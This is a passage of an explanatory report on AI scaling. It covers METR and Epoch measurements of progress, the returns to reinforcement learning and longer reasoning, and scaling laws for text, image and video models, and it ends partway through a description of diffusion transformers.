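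Some of the gains that people credit to better methods are thus available only to developers who also scale up. Small models also benefit from scale indirectly, because developers often train them on the output of large ones. This makes it hard to treat better methods as a substitute for scale, although a simple reading of Hooker's examples suggests that they are one.

Methods now appear to be improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

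Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the result but notes that it depends on unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and its rate otherwise stayed the same.

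### What the Epoch index can still measure

In Epoch AI's public data, the highest score on the index rose in a straight line between the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024 and September 2026. It gained about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The trend predicted a score of 165 for early September 2026. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released that month.

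The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before, but by September the index hadn't clearly started rising faster. This is slightly at odds with the expectation that lower loss turns directly into capability. Other sources of progress may have slowed at the same time, or the benefit may come later. The index may also be too coarse to show a change, since Epoch AI's trend gave a range of 162 to 171 for the next leading model.

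Measurements of the top models are getting less precise. The 90% interval is less than 3 points wide for o1, a leading model of December 2024, but more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which led in June 2026. The intervals of the other top models overlap almost completely with that of Claude Fable 5. When a model gets nearly everything right on most tests, its position depends on the few that are still hard for it.

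A single number also leaves out differences between subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on maths but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The trend in this number is plotted by date, so it combines the effects of compute and better methods.

### METR's task lengths

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. It tests the model on many tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months, and METR's later data showed it doubling every four months. Under the formula of Sinha and colleagues, the length would double steadily if the error rate per step kept halving at a steady pace.

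The method works only while there are enough tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks it described the larger set as nearly saturated. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer still, and can only be estimated by extending the curve past the data.

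Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This casts doubt on the measured speed of progress while models were passing through that range, but much less on the growth since, because difficulty rises almost evenly with the logarithm of human time for longer tasks.

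On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

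In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He cites internal data from OpenAI on the length of research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He notes that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, which office work often lacks. But employees may also give a model harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

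Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest loss of any released model in OpenAI's published figures and is one of the two models at the top of the Epoch index.

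## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also reach diminishing returns?

Since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, much of the rise in benchmark scores has come from compute used after pretraining. Developers use some of it for reinforcement learning (RL) before release, and models use more at inference each time they reason at length about a question. In the published curves, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of either kind of compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that compute by a roughly constant factor. People disagree about how large the factor is and how much of the gain depends on a good base model.

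### Learning from answers that a program can check

In RL on checkable tasks, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a maths problem are correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so RL needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

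Training with RL on many problems makes a model more likely to reason in ways that tend to reach correct answers, and longer chains of thought become worth the extra compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord illustrates this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which he thinks probably derives from it. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better on competition maths. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which RL had trained it to use productively.

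RL is also an inefficient way to learn, because an attempt of several thousand tokens may only tell the model whether it was right or wrong, while pretraining corrects the model on every token. Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

### Ord's exchange rates

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition maths exam. One chart plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, and each covers a hundredfold range on a logarithmic axis. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

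inference multiplier ≈ √(RL multiplier)

Ten times more RL is then worth about 3 times more inference compute, and 10,000 times more RL is worth 100 times.

Ord checked this against later models. OpenAI's chart for o1 and its successor o3, on another version of AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. With about ten times as much RL as o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a coding test and a science test, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But Ord only infers that increase, so the GPT-5 comparison doesn't really test the rule.

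He also estimates how much more RL compute would match a given increase in pretraining compute, though he calls this an educated guess. Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training compute helps about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By the square-root rule, RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match that. One of those studies used board games, so this figure is much less secure than the other two.

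At such rates RL looks like a terrible deal, yet it was a bargain at first because developers had spent so little on it. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the effect of a tenfold increase in RL on total training compute depends on where RL starts:

| RL compute before the increase | RL compute after | Total training compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5-fold |
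| 10 | 100 | 9.2-fold |

In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's RL had already used as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought other leading developers weren't far behind. In November 2025 he expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap RL scaling ended.

### How solid is the factor of 10,000?

On the o1 chart, accuracy rises 16.5 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute. The later chart's slope is one point lower, at 15.5, which raises the estimate by about 70%, to 7,400 times. Ord's 10,000 is a rule of thumb, but RL would still need a very large increase in compute at either of the lower figures.

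Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slopes are based on a few data points and depend on details that outsiders can't see. It also argues that the RL slope has probably improved, because OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of training costs, and developers have since found better methods and more varied tasks. If the RL line became twice as steep while the inference line stayed the same, ten times more RL compute would improve performance as much as ten times more inference compute, and Ord's penalty would disappear.

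More fundamentally, extra inference compute can't replace RL on every task. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some things they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. A base model allowed to write 100 times as much wouldn't match one trained with RL, because it wouldn't use the extra tokens well. Ord's rates describe small trades between RL and inference compute in a model that can already reason. For tasks within such a model's reach, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference compute is often more efficient than more RL.

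### A curve with an upper limit

The largest public study of RL scaling fits a different kind of curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models mainly on maths problems, and tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. They describe the pass rate R after RL compute C as

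R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the upper limit, the pass rate the fit predicts with unlimited RL compute. Each value of A applies only to one base model, set of training problems and recipe. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

B is about 2 for ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend. A run then achieves 10% of its eventual gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. It saturates far more abruptly than pretraining, where a tenfold increase in compute removes perhaps 29% of the reducible loss.

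The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The same approach worked for Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, where a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. But these forecasts extend the data only two- or threefold, and Ord's argument is about increases of 100 times or more.

Some design choices raised the upper limit, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it:

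| Change | Effect when tested |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | limit rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer formulas for turning rewards into updates | higher limit |
| Larger batches of problems | higher limit, slower start |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | higher limit, slower start |
| A larger base model | much higher limit |
| Generating attempts while training continues | mainly faster |
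| Different ways of averaging and normalizing rewards | mainly faster |

The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the limit barely moved, even when that component was the arithmetic or the update formula. The limit also varied by about 0.02 across three runs of the same recipe. Still, a developer who compared batch sizes in short runs would have picked the ones that did worse later, because the better ones started slowly.

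The steepness of these curves seems to contradict Ord. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the eventual gain takes only four times the compute, while Ord's figure for a similar stretch is thousands of times. But Khatri and colleagues tracked one model trained on one set of problems, while OpenAI's later chart combines training runs from two models. The long, slow climb may consist of several short ones, with developers raising the limit in between through new tasks, longer reasoning or a better training recipe. If so, adding compute to an existing RL run reaches diminishing returns quickly, and continued progress depends on finding new ways to raise the limit.

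Results from game-playing agents are also mixed. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small agents in two video games and ranked them with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, and the trend held up to 100 times beyond the smaller runs. On the usual Elo scale, an agent would outscore one with a tenth of its compute about 80% of the time. Average reward was much harder to predict than Elo. In one of the games, the best model size shrank over part of the range before growing again, and Zheng and colleagues argue that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL tasks.

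### What a higher score costs

Suppose a model answers a question for one cent and is right 20% of the time. With 100 times more inference compute, each answer costs a dollar and is right 80% of the time. The score has quadrupled, but the cost of each correct answer has risen from 5 cents to $1.25. That is too much for routine questions, but a very good price for solving a problem worth thousands of dollars if cheaper attempts wouldn't have solved it.

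A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but inference costs money for every answer. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than they did on training them. Making answers 30 times longer would therefore raise their costs far more than adding 1% to the training bill.

However, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell less, by about threefold in eight months. At Epoch's estimated rate, a hundredfold premium for long reasoning would disappear in two to three years.

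Epoch AI gives reasons for caution about its estimate. Much of the saving comes from small models trained to imitate large ones, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent. The cost of any given task still falls over time, but a customer who always wants the best available model keeps paying launch prices.

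### More reliable, or able to do more?

If RL only made a model more consistent at what it could already do, diminishing returns would be easy to explain. Researchers test this with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@1024, the model has become more reliable without solving a wider range of problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen3-14B rarely solved before training, RL on maths raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

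Across 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before RL and 2.66 afterwards. Yet 12.7% of the attempts after RL followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL changes only how often a model picks each strategy. The model can still end up solving more problems if RL makes a rare but correct strategy common, or fewer if RL suppresses a strategy that another task requires.

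On this account, more RL on the same problems adds little once a model nearly always picks its best strategy. To improve the model further, developers need harder problems or a base model with better strategies to choose from.

### How much RL depends on the base model

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied pretraining and RL separately. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose chess because they could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and ran RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived the law

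R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. The first term, f(L), is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and is higher when the pretraining loss L is lower. The second term is the gain from further RL. Its slope, g, is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with model size N.

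A better base model therefore started higher and learned faster, and more RL didn't remove its advantage. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the final score rose in absolute value from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. For larger models, RL barely changed pass@16, and more pretraining often improved it more.

Pretraining also had diminishing returns. As the training budget for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. RL was inefficient when it started from a weak base model, but once the base was good enough, adding RL worked better than further pretraining alone.

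Chess is a favourable case because the pretraining games and the RL puzzles have the same rules, so the pretraining loss measures something close to the final task. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, starting RL on maths from 14 points in pretraining, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They used only one model size, so the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

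Results for larger language models are similar. Llama 4 Scout overtook the final score of Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger Qwen2.5 models, in a range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, learn more from the same compute and data, though this advantage levels off with size. The choice of base model also affects performance outside the subject used for training. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same maths training, the two models' scores on many other subjects moved in opposite directions. But the Gemma model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the models didn't differ only in their pretraining.

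### Was recent progress due to pretraining after all?

GPT-5.2's large lead over GPT-4, at about the same loss, shows that post-training can greatly improve a model even when its base model hardly improves. This is consistent with the chess law, under which a developer can gain from more RL while the loss stays fixed. As an account of what changed from 2023 to late 2025, Don't Worry About the Vase is therefore right to credit post-training and reasoning with most of OpenAI's progress.

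But post-training depended on abilities that models had already gained in pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 was already good at using a chain of thought, which is why OpenAI set out to develop that ability. If better pretraining made base models smaller at the same loss, that helped too, because a model a tenth the size can make about ten times as many RL attempts with the same compute.

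Pretraining has contributed to progress in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February as it did before. Anthropic kept its losses private until 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). They also fall over time, and RL can't explain either decline.

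RL may still explain much of Anthropic's recent speed-up. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year, suggested in November 2026 that each developer's pace of progress roughly doubles once, when the developer starts large-scale RL for reasoning. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then followed a fairly straight line. METR, however, tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI doing research. According to Zvi's summary, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. Both interpretations are based on progress over time, while budgets were growing and methods improving, so neither shows that another tenfold increase in RL would still improve models as much as the last one did.

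OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved maths problems for more than a year before it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki says groundbreaking results began to appear after the switch. We would expect this if RL works better on a stronger base model. But OpenAI hasn't said how the new model's post-training differed from that of its predecessors, so the stronger base may explain only part of the improvement.

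## Do text, images and video follow the same scaling laws?

Text, images and video all follow scaling laws of the same form: the loss falls as a power law towards a floor. The constants differ and depend heavily on how researchers turn a picture into tokens, which makes it hard to say which modality is closest to saturation. Researchers still disagree about whether vision needs more data than language.

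### One architecture for every kind of data

The founding comparison is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). It trained the same kind of transformer on images, video, maths problems and image-caption pairs, and took its text results from GPT-3. Every model learned to predict the next token, with the same loss as a language model. Apart from the data, only a few settings differed between models, such as the ratio of width to depth.

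They turned images into sequences by shrinking about 100 million web images to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and listing the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255 and counts as one token, so a 32×32 image has 3,072 tokens. They also tried a compressed format, in which a separate network replaced each patch of a 64×64 image with a code from a fixed list, giving 256 or 1,024 tokens per image. Each video had 16 frames, each encoded as 256 tokens.

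| Data | Floor, per token | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none fitted | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Images, 256 codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Images, 1,024 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Caption followed by image | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
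| Image followed by caption | 1.97 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Video, 16 frames | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Maths harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Both exponents describe change with compute. In the two caption rows, the loss combines the image and the text.

Text is the only row without a floor, which may be why it seems to improve far more slowly than anything else. Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate a floor for text, even with the largest GPT-3 models. Leaving out the floor makes an exponent look smaller. Chinchilla's fit, which includes one, gives text an exponent of about 0.155, well within the range for images.

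The last column surprised the researchers, because the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 in every modality. Later studies of text found an exponent of about 0.5. Henighan and colleagues used much the same methods as Kaplan and colleagues, including the same way of counting parameters, so some of the agreement between modalities may come from shared errors. Their trends for data and compute also contradicted each other when extended far enough, and they suspected that the best split between model size and data might eventually change.

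### What the exponents leave out

The loss exponent depends on image resolution as well as modality, so it is a poor way to rank modalities by how much they still have to gain from scale. The three pixel rows come from the same collection of images, yet their exponent falls from 0.19 to 0.10 as the resolution rises. The floor per token also falls, probably because neighbouring pixels are more alike in a sharper picture, but the floor per image rises from 602 nats to 6,806 because the sharpest images have 16 times as many tokens as the coarsest.

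Compression also changes the floor. A 64×64 image has four times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, but its floor in the 256-code format is only 1,047 nats, because the encoding discards much of the fine detail. Video frames use the same format, but their floor is 0.95 nats per token, compared with 4.09 for single images. Most frames closely resemble the one before, which leaves much less to predict.

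When a model predicts raw pixels, most of its loss has little to do with what the picture shows. Henighan and colleagues measured how much better their models predicted an image when given its caption instead of a blank one. Models with a billion parameters gained about 8 nats per image, roughly a thousandth of the loss, which had a floor of around 6,000 nats. Web captions often contain little information about their pictures, so the share of the loss that depends on content must be larger than that, but much of it still comes from exact shades and textures that no viewer would notice.

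To see how much more compute could achieve, we need the size of the reducible loss as well as the exponent. The fits give these values for a training budget of one petaflop-day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP:

| | 16×16 pixels | 32×32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Floor per image | 2,026 nats | 6,806 nats |
| Reducible loss per image | 43 nats | 440 nats |
| Reducible share of the total | 2% | 6% |
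| Gain from ten times the compute | 13 nats | 90 nats |

The smaller images have a larger exponent, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts their reducible loss by 31%, compared with 21% for the larger images. But the larger images have ten times as much reducible loss, so the same increase lowers their total loss by about 1.2%, twice as much as for the smaller images.

These shares are only as accurate as the estimated floors. For the 16×16 images, the floor estimated from the amount of data is about 10 nats lower than the one estimated from compute. That difference is small relative to the floor but equals nearly a quarter of the reducible loss.

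A model can also keep getting more useful when its loss is close to the floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32×32 image models to recognize objects. The error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, well beyond the size at which the pixel loss had started to level off. Models of the same sizes trained only on object recognition overfitted. What the large models had learned about objects evidently lowered the pixel loss only slightly. A levelling pixel loss is therefore weak evidence that an image model has stopped improving at tasks people care about.

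### Could the complexity of the data explain the exponents?

Henighan and colleagues knew of little theory that could explain their results. They mention one simple proposal, by Sharma and Kaplan, which relates the exponent to the inverse of the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data can vary. For example, pictures of a vase taken from every point on a circle around it may each have millions of pixels, but the collection's intrinsic dimension is one, because only the camera's position on the circle varies.

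The reason dimension could matter is geometric. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. With D examples, the gaps therefore shrink as D^(−1/d). If a model's error on a new example depends on some power k of the distance to the nearest ones it has seen, then

error ∝ D^(−k/d)

Doubling the dimension halves the exponent. A similar argument applies to model size if each group of parameters handles one small region of the data.

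The theory predicts a smaller exponent for data with more independent variation, and the pixel models fit this prediction. Their exponents for model size fell from 0.24 to 0.22 and then 0.13 as the resolution rose. If k is the same at every resolution, the 32×32 images have 1.8 times the dimension of the 8×8 ones. That is plausible even though they have 16 times as many pixels, because neighbouring pixels vary together.

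Video fits the theory less well. A clip can vary in more ways than a still image, so its exponent should be smaller, but in the same 256-code format the exponent is 0.24 for video and 0.13 for still images. The theory could still hold if the relevant dimension is how much a frame can vary once the earlier frames are known. But it is easy to choose a dimension that fits after seeing the exponent. A real test would measure the dimension separately and use it to predict the exponent, which these fits don't do. Even a successful theory of exponents wouldn't tell us how close a modality is to its floor.

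### Does vision need more data than language?

Developers increasingly train one model on several modalities. Such a model has a single size, so it matters whether the best balance between parameters and data is the same for text and images.

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues found almost no difference in scaling. They trained 457 models from scratch on plain text, captioned images and web pages that mix text and images. The best model size grew as about C^0.52 for both plain text and captions, where C is training compute. When the loss was fitted without a floor, its exponent was 0.061 for captions and 0.042 for plain text. The models took images as input but produced only text, so the experiment doesn't show how scaling works for models that generate images.

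*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University, included image generation and reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained a single transformer from scratch on text, video and captioned images. For text, the model learned to predict the next token. For images, a ready-made encoder called SigLIP 2, which stayed fixed during training, turned each picture into a grid of vectors. The researchers mixed noise into these vectors, and the model learned to remove it, as diffusion models do.

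At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes to find the size with the lowest loss, first on text and then on images. The next table gives the resulting exponents for ordinary (dense) models, which use all their parameters for every token, and for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many small subnetworks (experts).

| Model | Text: parameters | Text: tokens | Images: parameters | Images: tokens |
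|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With 100 times the compute, a dense model learns text best with about 9 times the parameters and 11 times the tokens, and images best with 5.5 times the parameters and 18 times the tokens, so no single model size is best for both. If developers choose the best size for text, they must either train the model on too few images or use compute on more text than it needs.

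In a dense model, the best number of training tokens grows with model size as N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images, so the ratio of image to text tokens grows as N^0.57. Tong and colleagues calculate that this ratio grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion. The exponents describe only how the need for data grows, so they don't imply that a small model needs more images than text.

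Those are long extrapolations, because the reported results go up to 10^21 FLOP, which under the 20-token rule is enough for a text model with about 3 billion parameters. Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolating that far. If the exponent for image tokens were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the factor of 51 would fall to about 13.

A mixture of experts reduces the conflict because it can store more knowledge without using more compute on each token, and text benefits most from the extra capacity. The number of parameters active for each token can then grow more slowly, which leaves more of the compute budget for data and brings text closer to images. By the same calculation as before, the factor at a trillion active parameters would be about 10 instead of 51. The router, which sends each token to particular experts, also assigned more experts to text than to images, although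 the training method encouraged equal use of all experts.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the claim that vision needs relatively more data. In its 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grew equally with compute (C) for both text and images, each as C^0.50. For audio, the exponents were 0.62 for parameters and 0.38 for tokens.

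The two groups represented images differently, which may explain the conflict. Khandelwal and colleagues used a tokenizer to convert images into codes and trained the model to predict the next code. Their image loss also included the words of the captions. Tong and colleagues measured how well a model removes noise from the output of a fixed encoder. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their exponents probably depend on the tokenizer and the type of loss. Researchers have therefore found the greater need for image data with only one way of representing images, and have yet to show that it applies to vision in general.

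Images may also need more data because repeating them soon stops helping. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the second pass through the same images was worth 63% as much as fresh ones, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. Under their formula, endless repetition is worth at most twice the original images, while Muennighoff and colleagues found a limit of about 16 times for text. Part of the gap may come from the architecture, because mixture-of-experts models seem to overfit faster than dense ones. But if the gap holds up, a developer who runs short of good images will gain much less from repeating them than they would with text.

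### Do images need a separate encoder?

Most models that read images have a separate encoder, which turns the picture into vectors before the language model processes it. The alternative is to cut the picture into patches and feed them almost directly into the language model. Shukor and colleagues trained both designs from scratch and found that the encoder had no inherent advantage. Loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate, with an exponent of 0.0494 with an encoder and 0.0492 without. The models without an encoder were slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, one with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on questions about images, compared with 46.8% for the other design.

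In practice, though, developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a huge collection of captioned images. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared models without an encoder to models that used a pretrained encoder, SigLIP 2. The two designs had almost identical losses on text. On data that combined images and text, the models without an encoder were less efficient at every budget tested. At the largest budget, they needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

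So an encoder's benefit seems to come mostly from its earlier training. The benefit also shrinks with scale. Chen and colleagues extrapolate that models without an encoder would catch up at around 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or at twice that if developers trained them on five times the compute-optimal amount of data. Both budgets are a small fraction of the roughly 10^25 FLOP they estimate for pretraining Kimi K2.5, a recent large model.

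The date of the crossover depends on the kind of image. The models without an encoder had nearly caught up within the tested range on science and maths questions, because the pictures in them are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams. They were much further behind at describing photographs and reading text in images. The extrapolation also assumes the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. Enlarging both might preserve the encoder's advantage for longer.

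The training curves suggest why a pretrained encoder helps. Without one, the loss on image data fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Only the text tokens contributed to the loss, so the model could learn about a picture only by using it to predict text. At first the picture's representation was useless and the model made little use of it. In one pair of measurements, the share of attention that a middle layer gave to image tokens rose from 22% before the drop to 65% after it. A pretrained encoder supplies useful representations from the start and so avoids the slow phase.

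Removing the encoder also changed the best balance between model size and data. The exponent for model size rose from 0.46 to 0.57, because the language model now had to do the visual processing. Tong and colleagues, who kept a fixed encoder, found that smaller models trained on more tokens worked better for image data. The two studies measure different losses, but they give further reason to doubt that one balance between model size and data is best for vision.

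### Does training on images make a model worse at text?

Tong and colleagues found little sign that training a model jointly on text and images makes it worse at text. At 10^21 FLOP, their dense model trained on both had a slightly lower text loss than a model trained only on text, by about 0.02 nats per token. The mixture-of-experts version was worse than its text-only counterpart by about the same amount. Adding plain video didn't harm performance on text, but adding captioned images harmed it slightly. Tong and colleagues suspect this was because the captions are written in a different style from ordinary web pages.

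Khandelwal and colleagues measured more interference. They estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens, or 5%. Text also seemed to make images harder to learn. When they separated understanding images from generating them, text helped their models with understanding but hindered generation. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, found that joint training with text improved image generation. Again, the choice between codes and a fixed encoder could explain the difference.

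Developers can limit the damage by choosing when to add images. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared mixing in captioned images from the start with training on text first and adding images later in a higher proportion. With the same total amount of data, mixing from the start gave a lower loss on text, while adding images later gave a lower loss on captions.

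The late approach also became less attractive in larger models. It raised text loss by about the same amount at every size up to 3.5 billion parameters, but its advantage on captions shrank as N^(−0.5). If that trend continues, a model 100 times larger would keep a tenth of the advantage. Even in small models, the advantage may not have mattered much, because Liew and colleagues found that lower caption loss didn't lead to better scores on vision benchmarks.

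When models were trained on text first, a token of plain text was only about 1% as useful as a token of caption data for lowering the loss on captions. For web pages that mix text and pictures, plain text was at least as useful as more of the same pages. A developer with a strong text model therefore has a head start on illustrated documents, but still needs many captioned images to teach the model what pictures show.

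## Are image models still improving with scale?

Image generators are still improving with scale. In the largest controlled studies, their training loss keeps falling as training compute rises to about 10^22 FLOP, and standard measures of picture quality improve too. It is less clear how much scale reduces the mistakes people notice, such as misspelt words or the wrong number of objects, because better captions and better language models also reduce them. Image-recognition models are a separate case because developers judge them by what they can identify.

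### How a diffusion transformer learns

A diffusion transformer makes images with the same kind of network that language models use. An encoder, already trained and kept fixed, first compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, turned pictures of 256×256 pixels into 32×32 grids and cut the grids into patches, which became the tokens. Training then mixes noise into the grid. In the version that most recent studies use, the mixture is

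x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

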